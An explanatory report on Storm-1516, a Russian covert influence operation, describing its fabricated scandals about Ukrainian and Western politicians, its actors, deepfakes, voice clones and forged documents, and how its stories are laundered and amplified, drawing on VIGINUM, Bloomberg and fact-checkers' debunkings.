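# AI-generated media, deepfakes and fake journalists in Storm-1516 operations

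## What is Storm-1516, and what was reported about it in April 2026?

Storm-1516 is a coordinated, covert Russian operation to influence opinion in other countries through deceptive content and accounts. Since August 2023 its operators have invented scandals about Ukrainian and Western politicians and presented them as witness testimony, journalists' discoveries or news reports. The witnesses are hired actors or invented people, and the news outlets either do not exist or never published the reports. One typical story was that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a Bugatti sports car for $4.5 million, based on an invoice that the carmaker called a forgery. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* describes another, a fake BBC report that a stolen Cézanne had turned up in President Volodymyr Zelensky's office. Some of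 the stories reach powerful people. JD Vance, then a US senator and now vice president, repeated a claim from November 2023 that Zelensky's associates had used stolen military aid to buy two yachts for $75 million, and gave it as a reason to oppose further support for Ukraine.

VIGINUM, the French government agency that detects foreign digital interference, published a detailed study of Storm-1516 in May 2025. *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025), an account of that study by the Italian fact-checking site Facta, says the operation mainly aims to discredit the Ukrainian government in Western eyes and so weaken public support for military and economic aid. The operators also target candidates in Western elections and, at times, the Russian opposition. In February 2024, the month Alexei Navalny died in prison, they spread a story about supposed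 affairs between his wife, Yulia Navalnaya, and powerful men. The operation continues, and *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), by the American research group DFRLab, describes a campaign meant to undermine trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves. Western officials link the operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but VIGINUM could not confirm the direct involvement of the officer whom press reports name as its coordinator, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026).

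### Discovery and names

Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub in South Carolina, which studies online deception, discovered the operation in autumn 2023 and published their findings on 15 December. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) treats it as a case of narrative laundering, which means passing a false story through several apparently unrelated outlets and accounts until its origin is hard to see. The title refers to Operation Infektion, a 1980s Soviet campaign that blamed American laboratories for the AIDS virus.

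A story from October 2023 shows how such laundering works. In an Instagram video, a woman claiming to be a Cartier employee in New York said that Zelenska had spent more than $1 million on jewellery there. Zelenska was in Canada on the day of the supposed purchase, and fact-checkers established that the woman lived in Russia and had never worked for Cartier. By then the story had spread, first to a paid post in Nigeria and then to DC Weekly, a site that looked like a Washington newspaper but was run from Moscow, according to *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Big Take podcast.

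The name came later, from Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number as a temporary label for threat groups it has only begun to track. The Substack newsletter gnidaproject, in *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience*, describes the group behind it as almost certainly an offshoot of "Lakhta", the project that included the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's St Petersburg "troll factory". Babel's *Bloomberg*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives Neva Flood as another name for the same group. Microsoft uses "Flood" in its names for influence operations, so Neva Flood has the form of a permanent name, but most writers still use Storm-1516.

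CopyCop is the security company Recorded Future's name for a network of imitation news sites that AI fills with rewritten articles. John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and police officer now living in Russia, administers the network. Analysts disagree about whether these sites and Storm-1516's videos belong to the same operation. Recorded Future (2025) lists deepfakes, long dossiers and fake whistleblower interviews among CopyCop's own techniques, which leaves little to distinguish Storm-1516 as a separate operation. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026), an article for the German newsroom Correctiv about files hacked from Dougan, also treats the two as one, but uses the name Storm-1516 and describes Dougan as its presumed architect.

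VIGINUM distinguishes Storm-1516 from CopyCop. It says Dougan registers and manages the CopyCop sites, which it estimated at more than 290, and that Storm-1516's operators use those sites as one channel for releasing stories, alongside throwaway accounts and friendly or paid influencers. It adds that Dougan may also help produce the stories, which makes the distinction less clear. The French text of the study, issued by SGDSN, the government secretariat to which VIGINUM belongs, classes Storm-1516 as an "MOI" (*mode opératoire informationnel*), a recurring way of working that need not correspond to a single organisation.

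The choice affects every figure about the operation. Storm-1516's output is mostly machine-written text if every CopyCop article is counted, but mostly video, with stories in the hundreds, if only the staged scandals are. VIGINUM's division seems more useful because it lets researchers check whether the CopyCop sites carried each story.

### Deepfakes, clones, personas and borrowed pictures

Press reports tend to call all of this material "deepfakes", although much of it isn't. A deepfake is video, image or audio in which AI has generated or altered a person's face, voice or actions. For example, around the German election of February 2025, a video used a digitally recreated image of a real former adviser to Marcus Faber, the head of the German parliament's defence committee, to accuse Faber of being a Russian agent.

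After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, the operators circulated an AI-generated recording in which Barack Obama seemed to admit that the Democratic Party was behind it. The recording was a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person.

A synthetic persona is an invented person, such as a journalist or a witness, whose name, face, voice or life story is partly or wholly AI-generated. The persona "Jules Vincent" was presented as a French-speaking freelance environmental reporter. His X and YouTube accounts were used to launch a story that Zelensky and the financier George Soros planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. VIGINUM describes the accounts and their posting history but does not say how much of the persona was AI-generated.

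Reused footage, the least technical of the four, consists of real clips, stock video or photographs placed in a false context. In a 2024 video, a woman accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run in San Francisco in 2011. The picture of the crash was from Guam in 2018.

Many fakes combine these methods. One common mixture is a real video with an AI-generated voice or inserted scenes. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body under the National Security and Defense Council, calls this a "partial deepfake", according to Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare*.

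### Bloomberg's investigation

In late April 2026, Bloomberg published a long investigation of Storm-1516 by investigative reporter Stephanie Baker and data journalist Priyanjana Bengani. It described the network as the Kremlin's "most powerful covert weapon" in the information war. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026) quotes the phrase but suggests, more modestly, that Storm-1516 is one of the few networks studied in enough detail. Bloomberg's ranking has some support from *400 and Counting*, an analysis for the company NewsGuard by Maitland and Lee (2025). It found that covert influence operations had overtaken Russia's official state media in 2025 as the largest source of false claims about the war in Ukraine, and it singled out Storm-1516 among them. Baker and Bengani (2026) returned to Russian influence work in June with *Russia's Wiki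 Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, which reported on a plan that its operators called Project 2026.

The reporters identified more than 190 fabricated stories that had appeared since August 2023, largely by recognising features the stories shared. On the podcast, Baker listed a pro-Kremlin angle, a supposed whistleblower or obscure news site as the origin, and sources that nobody can check. Forged receipts often contain spelling mistakes. In the videos, the head may not move with the body, or the lips may be out of sync with the words.

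This method is sensible, but it would include stories from a different group that copied the style and miss Storm-1516 stories that departed from the usual pattern. It also favours fakes that somebody noticed. The figure is therefore best taken as the number of known stories that fit the pattern, and the true output could well be larger.

More than 40 percent of the stories were about Ukraine, and another third concerned elections in other countries. Many of the Ukrainian stories are about President Zelensky personally. They claim that he had ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, that he holds a Russian passport and owns a flat in Moscow, or that he bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa and an Iranian drone then struck it. Fact-checkers have refuted all of these claims. New ones appear every month and sometimes every week.

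The figures for individual countries are hard to reconcile with the overall split. A third of 190 is about 63. But according to Meduza's summary, Bloomberg also reported several dozen items aimed at Hungary and more than 25 aimed at Armenia, both with elections due in 2026. VIGINUM had already counted at least 20 election operations by May 2025. Together these come close to 63 or exceed it, even without the later fakes about Moldova. "Items" probably sometimes means individual videos or articles, several of which can belong to one story.

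Bloomberg found that the videos follow a common template. A purported witness or victim makes a false statement, forged documents appear as evidence, and the video often takes the form of a news report. AI processes both the sound and the picture, which can mean generating a face from nothing or changing a real actor's voice. Bloomberg's headline figures do not separate the two.

The finding that attracted most attention was that the group produced fake stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of the same quarter a year before. In late March and early April, new material came out almost daily. Elections account for some of this, since Hungary voted in April and Armenia was to vote in June. But Germany voted in February 2025, and Correctiv traced more than 100 fictitious German-language websites to the operation, as Facta reports. Elections alone therefore don't seem to explain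 the doubling.

Bloomberg's count of stories doesn't measure how many of the additional ones would have been too slow or too expensive to make without AI. Cheaper and better AI is the obvious possible explanation for the rest of the increase, but more money or more staff would have the same effect on the count. The podcast emphasizes how hard the fakes have become to spot within a year, which concerns their quality and not their number.

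### What Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation added

In the same weeks, the Center posted a statement on Telegram about Russian AI video, passing on research by Sensity AI, a company that specialises in detecting deepfakes. The statement was not about Storm-1516. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* and Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says* both describe it, and neither mentions Storm-1516 or Bloomberg.

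Sensity had identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos that formed what it called a "narrative kill chain", a modular system with different messages for each audience. Soldiers hear that the front is collapsing and resistance is futile. Videos for Ukrainian civilians are meant to exhaust them and make them accept Russian terms. Videos for Western viewers oppose Ukrainian refugees and further aid, and these are the only ones that overlap in subject with Bloomberg's report.

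The Center's own view is that Russia wants to circulate so much synthetic video that people can dismiss any true recording as a deepfake, including evidence of war crimes. Because this view is separate from Bloomberg's reporting, it does not confirm Bloomberg's findings. The Center routinely relays other people's research. Kohanets's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows* describes a statement of 20 March 2026 in which the Center passed on the European Union's count of 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025.

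Later reporting has probably mixed up the two sets of numbers. The Ukrainian Week wrote in June that Microsoft had recorded more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026, over ten a day, and applied Bloomberg's percentages to those videos. Microsoft may have made such a count, but ten a day is hard to reconcile with new material appearing "almost daily" in the busiest period, and the figure looks very much like Sensity's. The Center separately published a tally of 191 Russian operations with AI-generated content since the start of the year, which is easy to confuse with Bloomberg's "more than 190" but is unrelated to it.

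### Operations often confused with Storm-1516

Sensity's videos appear to belong largely to a campaign of deepfaked Ukrainian soldiers. Rosalie (2026), in a news digest of 23 April, says they show frontline troops telling "stories of hopelessness" and mix authentic and generated footage. The Center had been warning about such clips for months, and UNITED24 Media mentions both a late November 2025 analytical report on them and TikTok videos of Ukrainian troops supposedly surrendering en masse near Pokrovsk. The clips work by quantity. In a post quoted by RBC-Ukraine, the Center described a "massive flow of pseudo-testimonies" that creates the illusion of catastrophe at the front. Storm-1516 stories, by contrast, accuse a particular politician of a specific misdeed, usually with a document offered as proof.

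Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload and tracked by Microsoft as Storm-1679, sends fact-checkers and newsrooms false leads that use up their time and may draw them into publicising the fakes. Recorded Future (2024) cites a count of more than 800 organisations that had received such messages since August 2023, the month Storm-1516 appeared.

*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes Doppelganger as a campaign that publishes propaganda under the names of real foreign news outlets. Doppelganger is best known for near-perfect copies of the websites of papers such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists Doppelganger, Matryoshka and Storm-1516 as distinct campaigns that all targeted the same German election.

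In practice, these operations are less distinct. Storm-1516 also uses the logos of real media, as it did with the BBC's in the Cézanne story. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor that the United States has sanctioned over Doppelganger, tracked the spread of Storm-1516's story about the Burj Khalifa apartment, according to internal documents that Bloomberg obtained and Babel summarised.

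## How does a fabricated story get from its makers to a wide audience?

Several people usually pass along a Storm-1516 story before it reaches ordinary readers, and many of them had no part in making it. VIGINUM identified the usual route by studying 77 operations between August 2023 and early March 2025. The operators choose a claim, fabricate evidence for it and release it, often somewhere inconspicuous. They then launder it through foreign outlets and get larger accounts to promote it. If that works, other people repeat the story unprompted. The operators skip stages when they can, and some of their 2026 stories went almost straight to the large accounts.

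### Choosing the claim and making the evidence

Fourteen of the 77 operations accused Zelensky or people close to him of spending Western aid on luxuries. The supposed purchases included a hotel in the ski resort of Courchevel, the singer Sting's villa in Tuscany and a car that had belonged to Hitler. The theme has a small link to fact, since Zelensky's name appeared in the Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak of offshore financial records.

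Other claims build on real news. After Armenia removed Mount Ararat from its border stamps, the operators claimed in December 2025 that the government would also remove it from the banknotes and the coat of arms. *Disinformation update*, from the newsletter Gnida Project (2026), interprets the claim as an attempt to feed existing anger about the stamps.

Storm-1516 sometimes follows a fabricated story with another that builds on it. In the first operation that VIGINUM attributes to the group, a fake journalist called Mohammed Al-Alawi reported that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property in an Egyptian seaside resort. Four months later, a man posing as Al-Alawi's brother claimed that Ukrainian intelligence had murdered Al-Alawi for the report. Egypt's interior ministry issued a denial.

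VIGINUM does not describe AI as helping to choose the claims. This is weak evidence that people choose them alone, because an outsider could hardly tell whether somebody had asked a chatbot for ideas. There is better evidence about the next step, producing the content. AI supplies some of the faces and voices, but VIGINUM thinks the operators recruited people to act or record a voice-over in more than half of the 77 operations.

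They sometimes also build a website to support a story. In June 2024 they claimed that Zelensky had bought the Vuni Palace, a casino hotel in northern Cyprus, and the CopyCop network registered a site under the hotel's name. EBU Spotlight's *Claim that President Zelenskyy bought a luxury casino resort is false* cites a hotel spokesperson who said the existing company still ran the hotel. VIGINUM found at least seven web addresses that CopyCop had each registered for a single story.

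### The first release

The oldest method is the throwaway account, which the operators create or buy for a single story and use to present a supposed whistleblower's revelations. They used such accounts in all of their first 17 operations and in 45 of the 77 overall, on YouTube, Instagram, X, Facebook, TikTok and Rumble. Three YouTube accounts that launched different stories in September 2023 had been created on the same day a year earlier, which suggests that the operators bought them from one supplier. For some stories they posted the same video on two platforms, so if one platform removed it, the other copy survived and the "whistleblower" could complain of censorship.

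New accounts have hardly any followers, so from March 2024 the operators increasingly released stories first through accounts that already had an audience, such as pro-Trump accounts before the American election and German-language accounts before the German one. They also released stories through CopyCop's sites and social media accounts at least 18 times, mostly after May 2024.

AI contributes most on the CopyCop sites, where rewritten articles surround a planted story and make the site look like a functioning newspaper. Throwaway accounts have needed people who could stay in character. In September 2023, someone posing on Reddit as a German-Turkish woman accused NATO soldiers of assault and was still answering readers' questions days later. A chatbot could now do this, but VIGINUM doesn't suggest that one was used in this case.

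### Laundering

Laundering gives the story a source that people can cite. According to VIGINUM, the operators write an article that repeats the video's main points and place it in a foreign news outlet, most often in Africa or the Middle East. VIGINUM confirmed this step in at least half of the operations and considers it one of the group's main characteristics.

Fabricated stories often appear in an outlet that suits their setting. On 29 July 2024, a throwaway YouTube account posted a false story that Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, had used sexual services on a trip to Nigeria. The next day, an article appeared on the site of the *Nigerian Daily Post*. From 31 July, larger accounts spread the claim using details from the article, as if a local newspaper had uncovered it.

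VIGINUM has high confidence that the operators pay for these placements. At least seven articles carried a label such as "sponsored" or "promoted", or appeared in a section for paid content. *The South African*, a news site, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish a false report that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. A label does little to stop the story, because people who read on X that "Nigerian media" have reported something never see the label. Outlets regularly delete the articles after fact-checkers expose them, but by then posts citing them are already circulating.

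Language models may well draft the articles, but getting them published depends on contacts and money. At least 17 of the outlets had previously carried material for Lakhta, Prigozhin's old influence project, so the operators probably inherited some of those contacts.

In the campaign against Armenia's government in 2025 and 2026, articles by one regular writer served the same purpose as paid placements. Gnida Project found that story after story linked to articles by Okay Deprem, a pro-Russian Turkish writer, in Turkish outlets such as OdaTV and Veryansin TV. Turkish sources suited claims that Armenia was selling itself to Turkey, because readers could take a Turkish report as confirmation from Turkey's side.

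### Amplification and pick-up

Once the operators have something to cite, they try to reach the people they want to persuade. The CopyCop sites carry almost every story. More than a hundred of them spread the false accusation that Tim Walz, Kamala Harris's running mate in 2024, had sexually assaulted a former pupil. A language model can cheaply rewrite one article for a hundred sites, which would be tedious and expensive for people to do.

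On X, the operators depend on accounts with followers. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)*, a report on interference in Moldova's elections, describes a mix of real pro-Russian influencers, invented individuals and anonymous accounts that present themselves as news services. Fan accounts for famous political figures, including Ivanka Trump, also spread the material.

Some of these people are paid. The administrator of the X account AlphaFox78 admitted in November 2024 to taking $100 to post a video of supposed Haitian immigrants voting illegally for Harris. The money came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist known as Aussie Cossack, who has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since December 2022. Boikov had paid the account about ten times, at first for memes and later for political content.

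Other amplifiers say they are not paid. Daniel Gugger, probably the largest spreader of Storm-1516 material in German, told the broadcaster NDR that he received no money and got the material from Raphael Machado, the leader of a Brazilian nationalist group. Gnida Project also traced some posts on Gugger's Telegram channel to Boikov, so a single amplifier may have several suppliers. VIGINUM infers from posting patterns that a wider group of accounts is paid, but AlphaFox78's admission is much stronger evidence.

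The operators also use the comment sections of news sites. NewsGuard identified at least 194 inauthentic users who repeated Storm-1516 stories or linked to them under articles in outlets such as the *Daily Mail*, Fox News and Breitbart. Within days of a story's first release, a fairly constant group of Telegram channels spreads it to Russian readers, so material made for foreigners also serves as domestic propaganda.

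There is some direct evidence that amplifiers use AI to write posts. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that users had prompted ChatGPT in Russian to write posts for Rybar, a Russian military propaganda outlet. Gnida Project traced some of the output to accounts that also spread Storm-1516 stories, including one called Johnny Midnight. Those posts were not part of a typical Storm-1516 campaign, so it is unclear how often AI writes the posts that promote Storm-1516 stories.

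After that, the operators have less to do to spread a successful story, because Russian embassies, state media and other influence operations repeat it. Portal Kombat, also known as the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites in many languages, relayed at least 15 of the 77 operations. VIGINUM believes that most of this repetition is opportunistic or unwitting, but that the operators may have asked for some of it. It is hard to tell from outside whether a politician who repeats a story has been fooled or finds it useful. In April 2026, Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's main opposition party, repeated allegations from a fake memoir attributed to the former wife of Péter Magyar, the Hungarian opposition leader. His party's spokesperson later admitted that the information was false.

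### The apartment in the Burj Khalifa

The false story that Zelensky bought his mother an apartment in the world's tallest building shows that these stages can happen in a different order. It dates from June 2025, and leaked documents brought it back into the news in spring 2026. VIGINUM's list includes a similar fake from January 2024, about a Zelensky apartment in Dubai.

The new version first appeared on 2 June 2025 on two Arabic-language sites, Alchourouk in Tunisia and Vetogate in Egypt, according to Factchecker.gr's *False claim that Zelensky bought a $3.2 million apartment for his mother* (2025). The articles cited unnamed "reports" and the public records of Dubai's property authority. Neither fact-checkers nor the leaked documents establish whether the operators paid for the articles.

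The video appeared two days later and named a much better-known source, the Saudi broadcaster Al Arabiya. On 4 June, Johnny Midnight posted it on X with English subtitles. From 5 June it spread through pro-Russian Telegram channels, which also pointed to the Alchourouk article, and then through Russian news sites including Lenta.ru and Gazeta.ru. The Pravda network carried the claim in English, German and Greek. Jim Ferguson, a British politician who stood for parliament for the Brexit Party in 2019, posted it on 5 June, contrasting Ukrainians living under rationing with a president buying luxury property.

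In the story, the apartment was on the eleventh floor of the Armani Residences and was sold on 16 September 2024, the mother's 74th birthday. As proof, the video showed a document headed "Initial contract of sale", with a registration number.

Gwara Media's *Debunking Russian fakes. No, Zelenskyy didn't buy apartments in Dubai* (2025) traced that number in Dubai's land register to a plot in a different housing estate. The document was also the wrong type. In Dubai, an initial contract of sale covers property that is still under construction, but the Burj Khalifa has been complete since 2009, so a real owner there would hold a title deed.

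Gwara Media also compared the video with Al Arabiya's own clips. The video opened with two seconds of a real presenter, then cut abruptly to an English voice-over with publicly available pictures of Zelensky and his mother and footage of apartments. The date had the wrong font and animation, and the closing sequence was one the channel uses in live broadcasts, not on social media. Al Arabiya had published no such report. The Khodorkovsky blog's *A Leaked Kremlin Report Reveals How They Fabricated Zelensky Dubai Apartment Story* calls the video AI-manipulated, but ordinary editing could account for everything Gwara Media found. The voice may be synthetic, but Gwara Media didn't test it.

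The leaked report comes from the Social Design Agency, the contractor behind Doppelganger. It was created on 9 June 2025, according to its metadata, so the agency was assessing the story within a week of its first appearance. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* says 19 unnamed "project contractors" had shared the material abroad. The report separately mentions foreign bloggers with large audiences who posted it after publication began. It doesn't establish that Ferguson or any other named person was a contractor.

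By that date the agency had counted 415 items in Russian media and blogs, and 22 refutations worldwide. It also claimed 86 million views, which nobody has verified. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation had already published a denial, and Factchecker.gr followed on 10 June. Meanwhile Vitaly Borodin, who runs a Russian anti-corruption organisation, had appealed to the United Nations to investigate Zelensky. The appeal was real, so Russian media could report it accurately while repeating the false claim.

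The translated slides describe the story's distribution and reach in detail but contain nothing about who wrote the claim or made the video, so they don't prove that the agency fabricated the story, as the Khodorkovsky blog says they do. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, Gnida Project (2026) more plausibly infers from the wider leak that the people behind Storm-1516 coordinate with Russia's Presidential Administration, for which the agency works.

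The story started partway through the usual sequence that VIGINUM describes. Two foreign outlets had published material that could be cited before the video was public, and an account with an established following released the video, so the operators did not need an unknown whistleblower. The sequel about the Iranian drone followed around 2 April 2026, with an obscure Arabic-language portal as its source. In the same week, the operators used Alchourouk again for a claim that Ukrainian advisers had sabotaged American air defences in the Middle East.

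### What changed in 2026

The clearest change in 2026 was a move into Facebook advertising. Prigozhin's troll factory had bought Facebook ads to reach Americans before the 2016 election, but Storm-1516 had seldom used them. Gnida Project's June *Disinformation update* (2026) describes how Storm-1516's operators began to treat foreign and local audiences separately before Hungary's election in April 2026. Posts on X typically linked to fake news sites in English for readers around the world, while Facebook ads took Hungarians to fake sites in Hungarian. The Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz was the first to notice the ads.

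Ads can reach voters who have never followed a pro-Russian account, which is probably their appeal in a small country with its own language. Language models presumably make the extra sites cheaper to fill, though someone still has to set up the profiles and pay for the ads. Gnida Project suggests that looser moderation on American platforms encouraged the change, but this is a guess.

The operators used the same method in Armenia, though the division was less strict, since some posts on X linked directly to Armenian-language sites. A Facebook profile called "Armenia Current Affairs" advertised stories from several of these sites. One ad, which drew close to 500 comments, promoted a fabricated video in which the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, appeared to grope the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on stage. In late May the operators also advertised an English-language story about Ukraine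 in which the businessman Timur Mindich fled to Israel with 800 kilograms of gold. The story appeared on a counterfeit version of the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*'s site, and the ads came from a profile created a day before the campaign.

Counterfeit sites like these now partly fill the role that paid articles in African newspapers did. A copied site needs no cooperative publisher and already has a trusted name, but it tends not to last. In February 2026, days after the US Justice Department released millions of documents on Jeffrey Epstein, a fabricated report linked Macron to him. It appeared on a site imitating the French outlet France-Soir, according to Kyiv Post's *France Detects Russia-linked Epstein Smear Attempt Against Macron*. The article carried the name and photograph of a real *Le Parisien* reporter. According to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*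 (2026), NewsGuard alerted the reporter at 1.22 in the morning and the site was offline later that day, after more than a million views.

Dawn's *France 'detects bid by Russia' to link Macron with Epstein* (2026) reports that several accounts already known for pro-Russian disinformation posted that story at the same time, and many others followed. DFRLab found a similar pattern in the Baltic campaign of 30 July to 17 August, when X accounts with established links to Storm-1516 started or joined in spreading all four false stories. This is faster than having an unknown source, such as a whistleblower, introduce a story gradually, but it also makes the operation easier to recognise because researchers already watch those accounts.

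The same accounts now promote other Russian interests. Gnida Project found them spreading a Rybar graphic about attack drones launched from Cuba and material that favoured Rostec, the Russian state defence conglomerate. It also found them sharing promotional videos connected to Alabuga, which produces Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone. Whoever controls the network seems to lend or rent it to other clients, so a story can't be attributed to Storm-1516 just because these accounts spread it.

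## What in the videos is generated, what is acted and what is borrowed?

Most Storm-1516 videos combine actors, people whose faces or voices AI has generated or altered, and supposed evidence, much of which consists of forged documents and other people's pictures. AI has played a larger part since early 2024, but one of the most successful videos of that year used hardly any.

### The Harris hit-and-run video

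Around the start of September 2024, two months before the American presidential election, a video appeared in which a woman called Alicia Brown accused Kamala Harris of hitting her with a car in San Francisco in 2011 and driving away. Brown was supposedly a teenager at the time. A voice-over said she had injured her pelvis, ribs and spine, undergone eleven operations and lost the ability to walk. The video included an X-ray and a photograph of a car crash, and named a local television station, KBSF-TV, as the source of the story. It had 2.7 million views, and the story spread further on X and TikTok under the hashtag #HitAndRunKamala.

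Brown was a paid actress. CBS News found that the X-ray came from a medical journal and the crash photograph from a 2018 accident in Guam. San Francisco police said the alleged crash never happened. KBSF-TV doesn't exist, but somebody built a website for it, where the victim's first name was spelled "Alisha".

The video was persuasive almost entirely because of acting and borrowed pictures. The actress made viewers feel sorry for a particular person. The X-ray and the crash were genuine photographs, so they had none of the odd details that can give away a generated image, and the invented station made the story look like journalism. The video's makers may have used AI for the voice-over or the website's text, but the findings that exposed the video don't show whether they did. Either way, anyone with a camera, an actress and an image search could have made much the same video ten years earlier.

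The weakness of a borrowed picture is that someone may find the original. Fact-checkers found the original X-ray and the original crash, which largely settled the matter. A generated X-ray would have had no original to find. This may be one of the main reasons the operators use AI, though generated pictures can contain mistakes of their own.

### Actors

The operation's oldest way of producing a witness is to hire someone to play one. VIGINUM believes the operators recruit in Russia and abroad, and suspects they find the foreign performers through online services. The supposed Cartier employee seems to have been a student who had lived in St Petersburg, where the operators probably hired her.

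Storm-1516's operators take some care over casting. An Arabic speaker narrated a story claiming that Ukraine was recruiting Islamic State fighters, and a Spanish speaker narrated one claiming that Zelensky bought cocaine in Argentina. One French-speaking man appeared in three operations, twice in Paris and once in Courchevel. In Paris he interviewed people in the street to support a false story that the city would rename a bridge in honour of the Red Army.

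The acting is often poor. VIGINUM says the performers generally read out a text, probably one the operators sent them, and that most of the videos, particularly those in French and English, feature people with strong Eastern European accents. In many videos the actors are in disguise and the picture quality is bad. The bad picture quality helps the operators because viewers expect a secret recording to look rough, and it also hides details that might identify the actor or the room.

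A costume helped to link two of these performances. In October 2023 the operators released a video in which a supposed Hamas fighter, his face hidden by a headscarf, thanked Zelensky for a shipment of weapons. In July 2024 a man in what looked like the same outfit, against the same background, threatened that "rivers of blood" would flow through Paris. Microsoft attributed the second video to Storm-1516 days before the Paris Olympics opened, and a Hamas official called it a fake.

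Some scenes need very little acting. An October 2024 video appeared to show a man going through postal ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up the votes for Donald Trump. The county's election board recognised that the envelope and other materials were not its own. The account that first posted the video had links to Storm-1516. AI-detection software would not have exposed the fake, because the footage showed a real man tearing real paper.

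### Generated and altered faces

AI can put a false face on screen in several ways. It can replace an actor's face with someone else's while keeping the actor's movements. It can redraw only the mouth in real footage of a person, so that the lips fit new words. It can also generate the whole person from a photograph or a written description.

Redrawing the mouth is now common well beyond Storm-1516. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a separate network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that targets Canadians with divisive videos about the trade war with the United States. Its operators take the faces of real influencers, add AI voices and redraw the lips so that the influencers appear to read scripts, which are often written by AI. Someone who looks up the face will find a real person, which makes the false speech more convincing.

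Storm-1516 seems to use AI mainly so that the witnesses in its videos can show their faces. VIGINUM says that the early actors usually hid theirs, and that from about February 2024 AI tools let the operators present whistleblowers with their faces uncovered. Showing a real actor's face is risky because fact-checkers may identify the person, as they did with the woman in the Cartier video. A wholly generated face avoids this risk because it doesn't belong to a real person.

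Using a real person's face also lets a fake witness borrow that person's biography. The false witness against Marcus Faber looked like a man who had worked for him, and the "former student" who accused Tim Walz of abuse in October 2024 had the face of a real former pupil of Walz's school. However, the real person can come forward and deny everything.

The picture in the Bugatti video of July 2024 was made with AI, and Bloomberg's podcast describes visible traces of this in the footage. Even if the picture had been perfect, the carmaker's denial and the misspelled invoice would have exposed the story as fake.

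Published accounts are often vague about which of these methods the operators used. Facta calls the Faber video a deepfake that "digitally recreated" the former adviser's image, which could mean a swapped face, a redrawn mouth or a fully generated man. VIGINUM, which dates the video to early November 2024, calls it only a video in its account of the case. The two descriptions don't contradict each other, but a researcher counting deepfakes could get a different total from each source.

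### Cloned voices and synthetic narration

A voice-cloning system learns characteristics of a person's voice, such as pitch, timbre and rhythm, from recordings and then reproduces them in new speech. The words can come from typed text or from another person speaking. Ordinary synthetic narration is simpler, because it uses a ready-made voice that the audience isn't supposed to recognise.

AI narration probably appeals to the operators because it lets a Russian-speaking team produce English with an American accent without finding an American. One of the earliest public findings of AI in a Storm-1516 video concerned the voice in a clip from April 2024. In it, a supposed employee of a troll farm in Kyiv claimed that the CIA had set up the farm to make sure Trump lost the election. The following month the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed the voice was synthetic,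 which doesn't establish whether the picture was generated too.

The clearest case of a voice clone is the faked recording of Barack Obama that blamed the Democrats for the attempt on Trump's life. On 1 August 2024 deepstateleaks.org, a site linked to CopyCop, published three audio files presented as a leaked phone call between Obama and his former adviser David Axelrod. VIGINUM examined the files and concluded that AI had probably generated them, as did several news organisations and fact-checkers.

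A telephone call suits a forger because there are no lips to match to the words, and listeners expect poor sound, which can hide flaws in the voice. The cloned voice also had to sound like Obama only long enough to deliver the accusation.

It is less clear who made the recording. The Washington Post, in an October 2024 report that the Sun Journal reprinted, counted it among the most viral Russian disinformation aimed at Harris and connected it with sites and videos that John Mark Dougan and his associates had spread. The Bangor Daily News, summarising the same report, said Dougan was believed to be behind it. Dougan denied working with Russian intelligence. His network published the files, which is good evidence that he helped distribute them but doesn't show that he generated them.

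VIGINUM describes voice deepfakes of politicians as rare in Storm-1516's work. The operators faked one call with software and released another, supposedly a leaked conversation between Zelensky and his wife, which VIGINUM thinks actors recorded. The speakers use surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian that Zelensky also speaks. Listeners who heard both calls would have had no simple way to tell which one was acted.

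### Forged documents

Nearly every story about secret spending comes with forged documents. VIGINUM lists fake invoices, public registers, government papers, press articles, social media screenshots and film posters, and suggests that the forgers may work from photographs of real documents found online. The forgeries it describes could be made without AI. Someone changes the names and figures in a genuine layout, and the video shows the result for a few seconds while a narrator explains what it supposedly proves.

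A document lets the narrator give exact details, which sound like research. People can also share an image of it after the video has disappeared. But specific claims are easy to check, as with the registration number on the Burj Khalifa contract.

The forgers make some basic errors. One video showed an article supposedly from the British newspaper *The Independent*, possibly made by changing the text of a real page, that was dated after the video's release. VIGINUM calls such mistakes trivial, and they suggest that nobody checks the videos carefully before release.

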